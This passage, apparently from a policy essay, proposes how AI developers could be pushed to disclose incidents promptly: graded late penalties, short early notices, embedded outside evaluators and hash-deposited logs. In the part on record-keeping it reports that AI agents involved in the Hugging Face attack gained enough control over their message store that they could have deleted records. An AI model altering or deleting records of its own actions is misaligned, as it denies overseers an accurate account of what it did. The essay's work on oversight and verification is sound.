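Leniency doesn't have to be complete, though. With these numbers, any late penalty above 15 discourages waiting. If a developer has already waited and faces the 40% chance of exposure from the earlier example, any late penalty below 40 will persuade it to report. A penalty of 30 does both. Real regulators won't know the numbers, but the general pattern is sensible. Developers that report promptly should be treated best, and those whose secrets are exposed should be treated worst. Those that volunteer a late report should fall in between, with a penalty that rises each week they wait.

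Aviation has a similar scheme. US regulators generally waive the penalty for a pilot's unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a programme run by NASA. The time limit removes most of the benefit of waiting to see whether anyone noticed.

Leniency should also depend on whether the developer disclosed the incident before anyone outside asked about it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was late, but nobody outside had asked about the breach, so it would qualify for leniency for the delay. Google's public confirmation of Gemini's intrusions would not qualify, because it came only after a newspaper had asked about them. Without this condition, a company could stay silent until a reporter called and then claim credit for coming forward. Leniency for the delay should not reduce what the developer owes the victim for the intrusion itself.

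Developers can avoid much of the conflict between speed and accuracy by sending a short early notice and following it with a full report. The notice need only state what happened, when staff found out, whether the affected parties know, what remains unclear and when the next update will come. If the penalty for lateness depends on the date of this notice, a developer has little reason to wait until it understands everything. METR has proposed something similar for outside investigations. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into an incident and its causes could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner.

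OpenAI roughly followed this pattern after the Hugging Face attack, but it didn't give a date for the full report. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival, had asked for a detailed transcript. Without a date, he and other outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was late.

Observers have to accept that first notices will contain mistakes. METR's reviewers revised their account substantially after each return visit. If critics treat every correction as evidence of a cover-up, lawyers will advise companies to delay disclosure until they are certain.

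This remedy is only partial, because the developer still decides when to send the first notice. It shortens the delay for a company that is willing to report but afraid of getting something wrong, while a company that hopes nobody will find out still won't send a first notice.

### Making delays verifiable

Two arrangements could let outsiders check the detection date instead of relying on the developer for it.

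An embedded outside evaluator would work in the company continuously, not just after a scandal. With access to the internal list of suspected incidents, the evaluator could see when staff first connected an incident to the company's system, and whether a case on OpenAI's slow track was still under investigation or just waiting. Without publishing any details, the evaluator could report the number of undisclosed incidents each month and the age of the oldest, which outsiders can't find by searching the web.

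Giving an evaluator full access achieves little if the evaluator needs the company's permission to publish. Krueger's worry about dependence would also apply more strongly to someone who works at the company's offices every day. A regulator or an industry fund could reduce this dependence by choosing and paying the evaluator, and the contract could allow the evaluator to publish dates and counts without the company's approval.

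Existing arrangements fall well short of this. OpenAI announced outside assessments in November, but none of the terms Mother Jones describes lets an assessor announce an incident or when it was detected. The arrangement may also complicate the position of Transluce, which now assesses a company whose agents it had been tracking without permission.

The other arrangement is a set of preserved, time-stamped logs. The most important records for judging delays are those that people make, such as security tickets, reviewed alerts and messages between staff. A developer could keep these records private and still prove their age. Each day it would run that day's records through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file into a short string of characters, and deposit the string with an outside body. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different string. In a dispute months later,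 the developer could show the original records to a regulator, who would repeat the calculation and compare the result with the deposited string.

METR's experience shows why developers need to plan their record-keeping before an incident. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct in the time available. The reviewers had to estimate these times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. By July 19, agents also had enough control over the system holding their messages that they could feasibly have deleted some. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the records in any important way but couldn't rule it out. Developers therefore need to store such records where neither managers nor the AI systems under investigation can change them.

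A deposited hash proves that a record existed by a certain day. It can't prove that nobody knew earlier, because an employee may notice something without writing it down, and a company could leave an awkward record out of the day's file. An embedded evaluator could catch some of these omissions by comparing the records with what staff were working on. In the Medicare case, a hash of OpenAI's internal record would have let Australian officials confirm that it dated from August 12, but they would still have needed to ask the security team whether anyone had seen the intrusion in July.
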